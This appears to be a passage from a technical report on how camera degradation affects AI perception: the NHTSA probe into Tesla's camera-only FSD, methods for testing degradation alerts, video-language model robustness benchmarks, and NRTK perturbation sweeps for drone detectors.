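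The agency also wants the material behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that Tesla had handed over earlier. It writes that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. But Electrek, a news site that has long criticised FSD, acknowledges that it hasn't seen the contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what the document concludes.

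Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the letter allows the company to request confidential treatment, so the most useful figures may never become public. In early December the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall announced. The agency usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), so this one would end by about September 2027.

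### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In messages that Electrek published, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

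The argument about noise has some merit. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles than one that waits for both to agree, but it brakes for more false alarms. Braking for nothing is also a risk, though perhaps not a large one. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas on the day of its letter to Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

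The argument is much weaker for degradation detection. When radar reports a car 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty road, the software may not know which is right, but it has learned that something is wrong. For deciding whether to brake, that disagreement is a nuisance, but for deciding whether to alert the driver it is useful evidence. Fog and dust also affect radar far less than they affect a camera, and a vehicle ahead, the object that FSD lost or never detected in the further crashes, reflects radar well. (A stationary one is harder, because many radar systems filter out stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs.)

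Tesla's other answer is a technique called "direct photon counting", which it said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation from glare. The agency has asked for a technical description and test results. Presumably the technique feeds the network raw sensor values from the camera instead of a finished picture. That would fit the finding by Guo and colleagues that raw data improved detection in low light.

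How well glare can be corrected depends on whether the pixels are full. Suppose a pixel that records the road collects 1,600 electrons and one that records a dark car ahead collects 1,200. The difference of 400 is ten times the shot noise of about 40. If sunlight scattered in the windscreen adds 6,400 electrons to both, the road pixel has 8,000 and its noise is about 89, so the difference is only 4.5 times the noise. In the finished picture, the car is now 5% darker than the road instead of 25%. Software with the raw values can subtract the scattered light and restore the contrast, but not the signal-to-noise ratio. If the glare adds 9,000 electrons and a pixel holds only 10,000, both pixels are full and the car disappears from the image. A shorter exposure would keep them from filling, if the camera reacts quickly enough, and an event camera tolerates a wider range of brightness. It would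 be an overstatement to say that any of these methods eliminates glare. Fog is a different problem because it also weakens the light that arrives from the car ahead.

### Testing whether a car detects its own degraded cameras

The IIHS tests measure whether a car detects a pedestrian and brakes, whereas the Tesla investigation concerns whether a car detects that its cameras have become unreliable. A collision warning can't replace a camera degradation alert, because the system can give a collision warning only after it has detected the obstacle, and the degradation alert is meant for occasions when it hasn't.

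A car that detects fewer hazards can still be safer if it warns the driver when its cameras are degraded. Suppose that in glare, car A detects 95% of hazards and never gives such a warning, while car B detects only 70% but warns the driver in time for 90% of the hazards it misses. There is then neither braking nor a warning for 5% of hazards in car A, compared with 3% in car B. If every warned driver reacts, B is safer, although it would score much lower on a detection test.

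A buyer or regulator can learn most of what they need to know about degradation alerts from three measures, and the July letter includes a request for the data on each.

| Measure | Definition | Data requested from Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts | Share of episodes with degraded cameras in which no alert comes in time | True positives and false negatives |
| False alerts | Alerts per hour of driving while the cameras are good enough | False positives and true negatives |
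| Warning time | Seconds from the alert until the system hands over or the car reaches the hazard | Intervals from first obscurity to detection, alert and disengagement, and from last alert to crash |

To be in time, an alert must leave the driver enough distance to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. If the driver needs 2 seconds to look up and brake, the car covers 50 metres before it starts to slow, then another 45 while braking at 7 metres per second squared. The alert must therefore come at least 95 metres, or 3.8 seconds, before the vehicle. An alert one second before impact would be a true positive in a simple count, but a tester should count it as missed because the driver wouldn't have reached the brake.

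False alerts should be measured per hour because the software checks its cameras continuously. If it checks once a second and wrongly reports degradation in one check out of 1,000, it is 99.9% accurate on good frames but still produces 3.6 false alerts an hour. Most drivers would soon ignore them. The usual fix is to wait for several bad readings in a row before alerting the driver, but a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 75 metres during a three-second wait. A manufacturer can improve the detection rate, the false-alert rate or the delay by making another of them worse, so any one of these figures is almost meaningless without the other two.

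The tester also needs an independent definition of "degraded", preferably one based on the driving task. In the example above, the cameras are degraded whenever they can't detect a stopped vehicle 95 metres away. The software's own confidence is an unsuitable measure because it can be high when the software wrongly reports an empty road. A general measure of image sharpness is also unsuitable because it can reject a clear view of a plain wall, as LOVON's filter does. Testers could place a target at 95 metres, thicken artificial fog or lower an artificial sun until the detector loses it, and time the alert from that moment. They can then use the detection result as the correct answer for the alert test. The distance would have to change with speed, because at 10 metres per second the same car needs only 27 metres.

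A test of this kind should reproduce conditions that drivers encounter, such as low sun or blowing dust. These leave most of the picture looking normal and may hide only the few dozen pixels that contain the car ahead. FMVSS 127 mentions obstructed sensors, and the easiest way to obstruct a camera is to put tape over the lens, but this gives a black frame that simple software can recognise. A system could therefore pass the tape test every time and still have the fault that the agency alleges in Tesla's system.

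If a system warns the driver with a yellow message and no chime, its log may start counting warning time several seconds before the driver looks at the screen. Testers should therefore measure warning time in trials with ordinary drivers who don't know when the glare will come, and count it from the moment the driver responds.

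## Video-language models given disturbed footage

EgoPolice couldn't show how much of the models' trouble with police video came from blur, because nobody has a clean copy of the same footage. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with clear video and disturbing it themselves, so a model answers the same questions about both versions. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) does this with a benchmark called PVRBench.

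### Twelve disturbances

PVRBench takes its questions from two existing collections. UrbanVideo-Bench has 1,547 clips from drones and drone simulators, and asks about routes, landmarks and the next move. VSI-Bench has 288 indoor walkthroughs, and asks about sizes, distances and directions. He and colleagues added 12 kinds of disturbance in four groups:

- lighting: dusk, night, overexposure and shadow
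- camera motion: translation, zoom and rotation
- occlusion: a fixed or a moving object that blocks the view
- weather: fog, rain and snow

Each disturbance fits the scene and, unlike ImageNet-C's recipes when applied to video, stays consistent from frame to frame.

The benchmark has about 9,000 videos and 52,000 questions, but its two sources contain only 1,835 videos. The 9,000 probably includes one clean and four disturbed versions of each source video, which would make 9,175. The variety of scenes is therefore much smaller than the video count suggests.

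The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last row shows Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training with ROVA, the paper's own method.

| Model | Clean | Lighting | Occlusion | Camera motion | Weather | Average disturbed | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | 57 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 54 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 45 | 41 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 17% |
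| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57 | 48 | 41 | 44 | 47 | 45 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51 | 35 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with ROVA | 53 | 48 | 43 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 11% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% lower on disturbed footage than on clean footage. The paper's introduction wrongly includes that figure in the 11–17% range it gives for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages are relative to each model's score on clean footage. In percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro lost 7 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 18.

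Occlusion hurt every model in the table the most, and camera motion came second or tied for second. The camera-motion column includes translation, zoom and rotation, which shift the picture between frames, so it isn't a measure of motion blur, which smears the picture within a frame. The column doesn't separate blur from shake, although He and colleagues mention a blur kernel as one possible setting.

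The paper's formula multiplies each pixel by a mask value between 0 and 1. This can darken a pixel, but it can't spread the pixel's light over its neighbours, as blur does, or brighten it, as fog and overexposure do. The formula must be a simplification of what the software does, so anyone who wants to reproduce the test needs the code.

### Training a model to give the same answer twice

ROVA trains an existing model on pairs of clean and disturbed videos. The main steps are:

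1. Pick one of the four groups of disturbance at random, apply it to a training video and shuffle the frames.
2. Have the model answer a question about each version several times, with its reasoning.
3. Give each answer 1 point for the right format, 1 for being correct, 0.7 for matching the answer to the clean version and up to 0.3 for matching its reasoning. GPT-4o judges the matches.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

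A wrong answer can earn 2 of the 3 points if the answer and its reasoning both match the model's response to the clean version of the video. The remaining point, for correctness, discourages consistently wrong answers.

ROVA also selects its examples, skipping those the model already handles easily and storing the hardest to try again later. The value of this selection is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. In one table, accuracy is 48% without selection and 53% with it, but in the text the figures are 37% and 47%.

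ROVA raised the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 33% to 47% on disturbed video and from 51% to 53% on clean video. The 72B version rose from 45% to 56% on disturbed video, about level with Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the benefit carried over to disturbances absent from training. A Qwen3-VL model trained only on weather and occlusion scored about 53% under camera motion and 54% under changed lighting, both roughly 7 points better than a model trained on random patches. This is encouraging, but the same software generated the training and test disturbances, and those from a real camera could be quite different.

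### Why shuffling isn't a camera fault

Cameras do not deliver frames in random order. A bad connection can delay or lose frames, but frames normally carry timestamps, which the player uses to put them back in order.

Suppose a drone turns left past a tower. With the frames in order, the tower moves steadily to the right across the picture. Shuffling the frames makes it jump about, and they then fit a right turn as well as a left one. ROVA still rewards the model for giving the same answer as for the ordered clip. The model can do this only by using clues within single frames or by guessing what drones usually do.

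He and colleagues found that shuffling gave a small gain in overall accuracy, which suggests that few of their questions depend heavily on order. About 11% of VSI-Bench's questions ask in what order objects appear. Order can be decisive in police footage, such as when the question is whether an officer drew a weapon before or after a suspect did. A department considering a model trained this way should test it separately on such questions.

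It is also unclear whether the benchmark shuffles its test videos. Shuffling isn't one of its twelve disturbances, but the paper describes the benchmark's masks by referring to an equation that includes it. If the videos are shuffled, part of the measured loss comes from the shuffling and has nothing to do with cameras.

### Choosing which frames to trust

He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, took another approach and used no artificially disturbed video in training. They argue that video-language models suffer from a "Blind Trust Problem": the models treat every frame as equally reliable, and remain just as confident when the footage is poor. Their system, Robust-TO, first gives each frame a disturbance score

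d = (d_blur + d_bright + d_block) / 3

with three parts:

- d_blur = 1 − min(1, V/500), where V is the variance of the Laplacian, the filter that LOVON uses to reject blurred frames
- d_bright = 2 × |m − 0.5|, where m is the frame's mean brightness from 0 to 1
- d_block = 1 − the share of pixels that lie on a clear edge, on the assumption that a blocked view has few edges

It then ranks frames by (1 − d) × relevance, where relevance measures how well the frame matches the question. A clear frame with V = 400, m = 0.4 and edges on 30% of its pixels has parts of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, so d is 0.37. A frame full of glare, with V = 250, m = 0.9 and edges on 10%, has parts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so d is 0.73. If relevance is 0.5 for the clear frame and 0.7 for the glare, their scores are 0.32 and 0.19, so the clear frame ranks higher. This matters because glare can look relevant. In one of the paper's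 examples, headlights reflected on a wet road resembled the fountain in the question.

Before averaging, Robust-TO also rescales each part so that the best frame in the video gets 0 and the worst gets 1, a step the worked example leaves out. If every frame of a night clip has a blur score between 0.90 and 0.95, the frame at 0.90 gets 0, the same as the sharpest frame in a clear clip. The average can therefore be used to rank frames within a clip, but not to detect that the whole clip is too poor to use.

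Noise can also make the blur score unreliable, as it can LOVON's filter. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels is enough on its own for a perfect sharpness score, so footage from a covered lens in the dark could pass as sharp. This did no visible harm in the paper's tests, where Robust-TO was about as accurate with added noise as with motion blur.

After selecting 4 to 12 frames, Robust-TO splits the question into parts and sends each to a suitable tool, such as an object detector or a text reader. It multiplies each tool's confidence by the average reliability (1 − d) of the worst third of the frames the tool received. For example, if a detector has a confidence of 0.9 from six frames with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the worst two average 0.4 and the confidence falls to 0.36. Averaging all six would have reduced it only to 0.63. The model bases its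 answer mainly on the high-confidence results, and uses the weakest only when no better ones are available.

### How much Robust-TO helps

On the four tasks from UrbanVideo-Bench, the score fell from 57.3% on clean video to 54.3% on disturbed video, a loss of 3.0 points. The paper's headline figures, 56.4% and 54.3%, differ by only 2.1 points because the clean figure covers eight tasks rather than these four. The table compares models on the same four tasks.

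| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Low light | Average of five disturbances | Points lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 37.7 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.9 | 17.0 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| Video-R1 (Qwen3-VL 7B) | 52.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO (Qwen3-VL 7B) | 57.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 54.3 | 3.0 |

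Motion blur reduced every model's accuracy more than low light did. Robust-TO led Video-R1, the best of the other systems, by 5.8 points on disturbed video, but it also led by 5.3 points on clean video. Most of its advantage therefore comes from answering questions better in general. The other half a point could easily be chance, since the test has only 1,028 questions.

Comparing results with and without frame selection gives a fairer measure of its effect. With a Qwen2.5-VL model, selection raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.1% on disturbed video and from 49.1% to 50.7% on clean video, so it seems to help more when some frames are bad.

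The test suits this method particularly well because He and colleagues disturbed only 40–60% of the frames in each video. If a system samples 32 frames and 60% are disturbed, about 13 are still clean, and Robust-TO needs at most 12. Real footage often has fewer clean frames because poor visibility tends to last, as it did in the Rochester recordings, and frame selection can't help much when there are none.

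Robust-TO is also too slow for live use. It took about 158 seconds per question with frame selection and 244 without it, on clips averaging 38 seconds. That might be acceptable for reviewing evidence.

The paper also compares its disturbance score with two standard measures of image quality, NIQE and BRISQUE. Under motion blur, it reports 53.4% accuracy with its own score and 46.1% with BRISQUE. But in the main results, the same Qwen2.5-VL version of Robust-TO reaches only 47.0% under motion blur. If the main results are correct, the advantage over BRISQUE shrinks from 7.3 points to 0.9, and BRISQUE would give higher accuracy under noise, glare and low light. The paper is therefore weak evidence that its score is better than a standard one.

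### Does confidence stay the same?

The Blind Trust Problem makes claims about both accuracy and confidence. It reports that leading models lose 15–30 percentage points of accuracy, but in its own results GPT-4o lost 5.2 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6.2, and the largest loss was 9.4. The claim is closer to the results if its figures are percentages of the clean score, since the losses then range from 14% to 35%. GPT-4o (14%) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (35%) lost the same shares of their clean scores on PVRBench, even though those scores were much higher. The same group ran both tests with the same disturbance software, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

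The claim about confidence has less support. The paper's main evidence for it is a handful of case studies in which an ordinary model gives a wrong answer too confidently. Examples chosen because the model failed can't show whether its confidence usually falls when the picture gets worse.

The examples also contradict the part of the claim that models remain unaware of the damage. In one, the model's output includes "visibility is poor and some frames are blurry", then advises a drone to descend towards a forest. In another, the output mentions that motion blur partly hides a number plate, but still gives a wrong reading of the plate. These models described the problem but answered as if they had enough evidence. Allowing "can't tell" as an answer, and rewarding it when it is right, might be enough to fix this.

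A proper test would ask the model how confident it is in each answer, on both versions of each video. If a model's average confidence were 80% on both while its accuracy fell from 57% to 38%, the claim would hold for that model. It may well not hold for all systems, since the Rochester scene classifier often had low confidence on unclear footage.

### Damage that people see and damage that matters

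In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about still images, which allowed them to compare many more kinds of damage. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven simple changes such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in total. Their main results cover nine open models. Of their two question sets, MMBench mostly requires looking at the picture, while MMMU-Pro relies more on knowledge and reasoning.

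The damage that looks worst to a person is often not the damage that reduces accuracy most. On MMBench, the mildest setting of glass blur, which moves pixels within small neighbourhoods, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while cutting brightness to a tenth lowered it by 1.6. A separate table in the paper gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models under the same darkening, so the exact figure is doubtful, but even 4.0 is only about half the loss from glass blur. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the picture, so tests of any system that resizes video before analysis should include that step.

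The next table shows how many points the InternVL3.5 models lost on MMBench.

| Corruption | Settings from low to high | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Smoothing width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Motion blur | Kernel of 5, 9, 15 pixels | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Shot noise | 25, 10, 5 (lower is noisier) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG | Quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

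Glass blur did less harm to the models as its severity rose, even though the picture looks worse to a person. The listed settings change only the amount of smoothing, so stronger smoothing probably hides the jagged pattern of displaced pixels. Saxena and colleagues suggest that displaced pixels are so damaging because these models cut a picture into small patches, and a patch with disordered pixels no longer resembles anything the models learned.

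Losses from motion blur grew steadily, as expected. Motion blur wasn't among the five worst corruptions for Qwen3-VL 30B at high severity. The fifth-worst reduced its score by 5.7 points, so the loss from motion blur was at most that large. Models clearly differ in how much motion blur affects them.

The small loss from darkening is weak evidence about night video, because multiplying every pixel by 0.1 adds no noise or motion blur and keeps most of the detail. Feng and Zhou's simulated darkness included sensor noise, and their ordinary detector lost most of its accuracy at the darkest settings. The shot-noise row is probably a better guide to accuracy in poor light than the darkening result.

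The JPEG figures also understate the harm from video compression. JPEG doesn't produce the errors that spread between video frames, and MMBench's questions tend to be about the main content of a picture, not the small objects that compression harms most.

Saxena and colleagues also found that a higher severity sometimes did less harm than a lower one. This happened for 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They rule out chance because each corruption always produces the same picture, but the choice of questions is still random. They used 869 questions from MMBench, so one changed answer moves the score by about 0.1 points, and many of these reversals may be that small. The glass-blur pattern is more convincing because it appeared in several model families.

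### Questions that need no picture

Models can answer some visual questions correctly without seeing the image, from general knowledge or by guessing. No amount of blur will affect those answers, so they make a model look more robust than it is. Saxena and colleagues corrected for this by running each model with the picture removed:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture

relative corruption error = points lost / visual gain

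A relative corruption error of 100% means that the damaged picture was worth no more than having no picture at all.

Measuring lost accuracy as a share of the visual gain can change which benchmark appears more affected. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the blur removed about 17% of the gain on MMBench and 46% on MMMU-Pro. For the InternVL3.5 models on MMBench, the strongest motion blur removed about 16% of the visual gain, although it lowered accuracy by only 8% of the clean score.

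The corrected figure is unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL 4B gained only 7.1 points from the pictures in MMMU-Pro, a difference that could shift by several points with another sample of a few hundred questions. Its average relative corruption error was −6.8%, probably because this question set hardly tests the model's vision. Taken literally, the negative figure would mean that damaging the pictures helped.

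The same correction would be useful for video. If a model could score 25% on PVRBench without the video, GPT-4o's fall from 59% to 51% would be a loss of 24% of what it gained from watching, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's fall from 51% to 33% would be a loss of 69%. A police department could easily measure a model's score without video by asking the same questions about a blank clip.

### Newer models in difficult scenes

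*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, on 7,183 still images of scenes where a robot might work. It sorts the difficulties by physical cause: unusual viewpoints, poor lighting, clutter or occlusion, and materials such as glass. It has no category for motion blur or compression.

Part of the set pairs ordinary pictures with versions that image generators made harder, for example by adding clutter or glare. On the harder versions, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models and from 64.3% to 40.1% for the newer Qwen3.6 models. InternVL3.5 fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. Ranking these models by points lost would put InternVL3.5 first, even though it was the least accurate on both versions.

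Qwen3-VL's loss of 15.5 points is much larger than the average loss of about 2 points for the same three models over the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench. The questions probably explain much of the gap. Wu and colleagues often ask a model to mark an exact position, which is harder than recognising the main subject of a picture, and their edits can hide the object in question. In both studies, a larger model wasn't always a safer choice. InternVL3.5 14B scored lower overall than the 4B version on RoboStressBench, and the rate of severe failures on VLM-RobustBench didn't follow model size.

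GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% overall on RoboStressBench, well behind the 58.1% of the best open model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. This is partly because the benchmark accepts a bounding box only if its IoU is at least 0.95. A box 100 pixels wide that is 3 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 97/103, or 0.94, and fails. GPT-5.5 reached an IoU of 0.50 on 80.3% of its boxes, but 0.95 on only 15.0%. It also scored highest of all the models on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations. The 0.95 threshold may be justified for a robot arm, but it is far too strict for finding a person in a video.

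Wu and colleagues also built a system, StressDART, to repair the pictures. It identifies the main problem, has an image generator correct it, and gives the model both the original and the corrected version. This raised Qwen3-VL 4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. But the generator sometimes changed details that mattered to the question, which turned correct answers into wrong ones. That makes the method risky for police footage, where an invented detail could end up as evidence.

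The newest commercial models in these four papers are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, but they were tested only on still images. The newest one tested on video is Gemini 3 Pro. None of the papers tests GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. PVRBench keeps the disturbance for each video fixed, so these models' scores would be directly comparable with those of the older models.

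## A perturbation sweep for a drone detector

PVRBench keeps its disturbances fixed so that researchers can compare models, but a team that wants to put a detector on a drone needs to know how much haze or blur that detector can tolerate before it stops being useful. A perturbation sweep measures this by increasing one type of degradation in steps and scoring the detector at each step.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is free software for this kind of test. Kitware, a US software company, develops it for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Department of Defense programme that builds shared tools for testing AI. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the toolkit grew out of research for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comparing human and machine vision. NRTK's *v1.0.0* release notes list 27 perturbations for still images and defer video support to later versions.

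In April 2026, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrated the toolkit on a drone detector. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, they take the role of a test engineer who must certify the detector and is worried about haze and about rain on the lens.

### The parts of the test

A companion software library called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) defines how the four parts fit together:

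- The **dataset** is one aerial photograph from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, with a list of the objects in it.
- The **model** is YOLO11n, the smallest version of the YOLO11 detector.
- The **metric** is mAP₅₀.
- The **perturbation** changes the photograph before the model receives it.

The tester sets up the first three once and then changes only the perturbation.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis begin with an identity check, which runs the whole test with a perturbation that changes nothing (here, a haze factor of zero). The detector's output should stay exactly the same, so the score must be 1.0, and it was. A lower score would mean a fault in the test. For example, some programs store colours in the order red, green, blue and others in reverse. If the test confused the two orders, the detector would receive oddly coloured pictures and the tester would blame the haze for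 the lower score.

### Haze and water droplets

The haze sweep has 30 evenly spaced steps, from a factor of 0 to 2.7. The score fell almost linearly and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared first, and those in the background were mostly gone by a factor of about 1.0. RichardWebster and Veenhuis conclude that flights in haze above a factor of 1.5 would need some mitigation or a detector trained further.

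They say the detector kept finding objects near the bottom of the frame for longer because a depth map made the haze thicker towards the horizon. But the printed code for the sweep doesn't pass a depth map to the perturbation, and without one NRTK treats the scene as a flat plane. The detector may have kept finding those objects for longer because they were closer to the camera and therefore larger in the image.

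A haze factor of 1.5 also means little to a pilot. *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026) renders haze with the standard Koschmieder model, in which contrast falls to e^(−βd) of its original value over a distance d, where β measures the thickness of the haze. If NRTK's factor corresponds to βd, a factor of 1.5 leaves 22% of the contrast. If that loss occurred over 100 metres, visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, would be about 200 metres. A pilot could compare that figure with a weather report.

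The droplet sweep has 15 steps, from 0 to 275 drops on the lens. The score fell here too, but less smoothly, because it also depends on where the drops land. The detector missed some fully visible objects when drops blurred their surroundings. RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating the test with several random seeds, which determine where the drops go. Their own sweep uses only one seed, so readers can't separate the effect of adding drops from the effect of their placement.

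### What a score of 0.5 would mean

The detector found 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and 1 motorcycle in the clean photograph. The metric averages over the four classes, so the motorcycle counts for a quarter of the score, as much as all 15 cars together. If haze hid the motorcycle and both trucks, the score would fall to 0.5, even though the detector would still find 20 of the 23 objects. If it hid every car and nothing else, the score would be 0.75.

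The list of objects also comes from the detector itself, as in Aqqa and colleagues' compression test, so the sweep measures consistency rather than accuracy. A detector that was wrong about everything could score 1.0 throughout if it made the same errors each time.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis say they used one image to keep the demonstration manageable and that a real analysis needs a more representative set of images. The demonstration is good evidence that the software works, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well YOLO11n would perform on a drone.

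### Physical settings in place of severity levels

The severity levels of ImageNet-C have no physical unit. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used three standard measures of image difference to calculate how much each level changes the picture. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured change didn't rise steadily with the level. These measurements make different libraries easier to compare, but an engineer can't tell from them what speed or exposure time a level stands for.

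Several of NRTK's perturbations use physical quantities instead. They rely on pyBSM, a model of cameras and lenses that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed. LeMaster and Eismann (2017) introduced the model in *pyBSM* and tried it with an object-detection algorithm.

| Effect | What the tester sets | Where the figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Typical angle of shake during one exposure | A gyroscope on the camera mount |
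| Steady turn | Turning rate and exposure time | Flight log and camera settings |
| Defocus | Size of the spot that a point of light makes | A picture of a small, distant lamp |
| Sensor noise | Exposure time, read noise, pixel capacity, bit depth | The sensor's data sheet |
| Air turbulence | Strength of turbulence near the ground, with distance, altitude and wind | Measurements on site |

The defocus perturbation only approximates real defocus. NRTK's *Optical Transfer Function Examples* describes it as a Gaussian blur, which fades gradually from the centre, whereas a badly focused lens typically spreads a point into a disc with a fairly definite edge. Turbulence blurs distant objects because pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts, so it matters more for a long-range camera than for a drone 50 metres up.

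For vibration, the model assumes many small random movements within one exposure. The share of contrast left in a pattern of stripes is

H = exp(−2π² · s² · u²)

where s is the root-mean-square angle of the shake in radians and u is the number of stripe pairs per radian. Surf Wiki's *Jitter (optics)* writes the same equation as exp(−k²σ²/2), with k = 2πu and σ = s. If the shake is vertical as well as horizontal, the exponent gains a second term of the same form.

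The equation comes from an older sensor model by Eismann and Ingle, and pyBSM's documentation notes that the original failed to square π. For a shake of 1 pixel and stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, this error raises the predicted remaining contrast from 82% to 94%.

To work in pixels, the team multiplies s by the focal length in pixels and counts u in stripe pairs per pixel. If a drone camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels sits on a mount that shakes by 0.1 degrees (0.00175 radians), the picture moves by about 2.6 pixels, and stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep 26% of their contrast. With a stabilised mount that holds the camera to 0.01 degrees, the stripes keep 99%. If the detector scores nearly the same at both settings, the team can save the cost of the stabilised mount.

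Vibration blur isn't a good substitute for the blur of a turning or fast-moving camera. A steady 10-pixel streak spreads light with a standard deviation of 2.9 pixels. Vibration with the same standard deviation leaves 19% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, but the streak removes them completely. For a panning camera, a tester should use pyBSM's separate function for steady motion.

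### A vibration sweep with most of its steps wasted

NRTK's *Demonstrating Motion Jitter Perturbations* applies the vibration model to the same photograph. The sweep has 30 steps, from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ radians, each about 2.3 times the one before. Detection fell rapidly as the shake grew. The detector lost trucks and the motorcycle more easily than cars and people, and small objects more easily than medium ones.

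Of the 30 steps, 25 are below 0.00001 radians, which is too small to test anything. At 100 metres, that angle moves the view by a millimetre, while each pixel covers about 29 millimetres. (The starting value is also pyBSM's default for turbulence strength, so it may be left over from another test.) Evenly spaced steps from zero to the largest shake the aircraft will experience would have shown much more of the decline.

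The figure of 29 millimetres is a guess, because the notebook divides an assumed human height of 1.7 metres by 58 pixels, the average height of the people in the photograph. A camera looking down at 45 degrees foreshortens a standing person to about 1.2 metres, which would make the true figure nearer 21 millimetres.

Physical settings, unlike severity levels, can fail to match the real camera. In an example for a real camera with a 200-millimetre lens, pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* lists the focal length as 35 millimetres. Anyone who copied that value would simulate less than a fifth of the correct blur in pixels. The defaults are also risky. By default, pyBSM simulates an almost noiseless sensor, with no read noise and pixels that each hold 100 million electrons, compared with 51,000 in the example camera. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* has a more realistic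 default of 100,000 electrons, but its default exposure of 30 milliseconds is far too long for a drone in sunshine.

### How well the simulated effects match real cameras

Kitware has checked the code more thoroughly than the realism. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), last updated in February, lists correct calculation and reproducible results as verified, and realism as "in progress". It recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but advises against using it as the only form of validation, for regulatory certification or to predict precisely how a model will perform in use. So the imaginary engineer in the April demonstration, who has to certify a detector, would need more than the sweeps shown there.

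The camera model is better validated than the toolkit as a whole. pyBSM's release page cites a 2018 validation paper by LeMaster and colleagues, who compared pyBSM's predictions with laboratory measurements of contrast, electron counts and signal-to-noise ratio. That comparison tests the simulated picture, but not whether a detector loses as much accuracy on simulated pictures as on real ones, and the two losses may differ. The weak correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found between scores on artificial and real fog is a reason for caution, although their method of simulating fog differed from NRTK's.

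Motion is a particular weakness. Olson, Gaudiosi and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical evaluation of motion-based MTF for full-motion video*, extended pyBSM to calculate each frame's blur from a record of where the camera was pointing. They report discrepancies between this method and the traditional formulas. A formula with one setting gives every frame the same blur, but a real camera may turn quickly in one frame and hardly at all in the next.

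pyBSM's blur functions also assume the same blur across the whole picture, as ImageNet-C's motion-blur recipe does. NRTK's *High-Frequency Vibration Simulation Module* leaves out rolling shutter and complex movement. As of July 2026, the newest version in NRTK's release list was 1.0.4, and Kitware had planned video support for 1.1.

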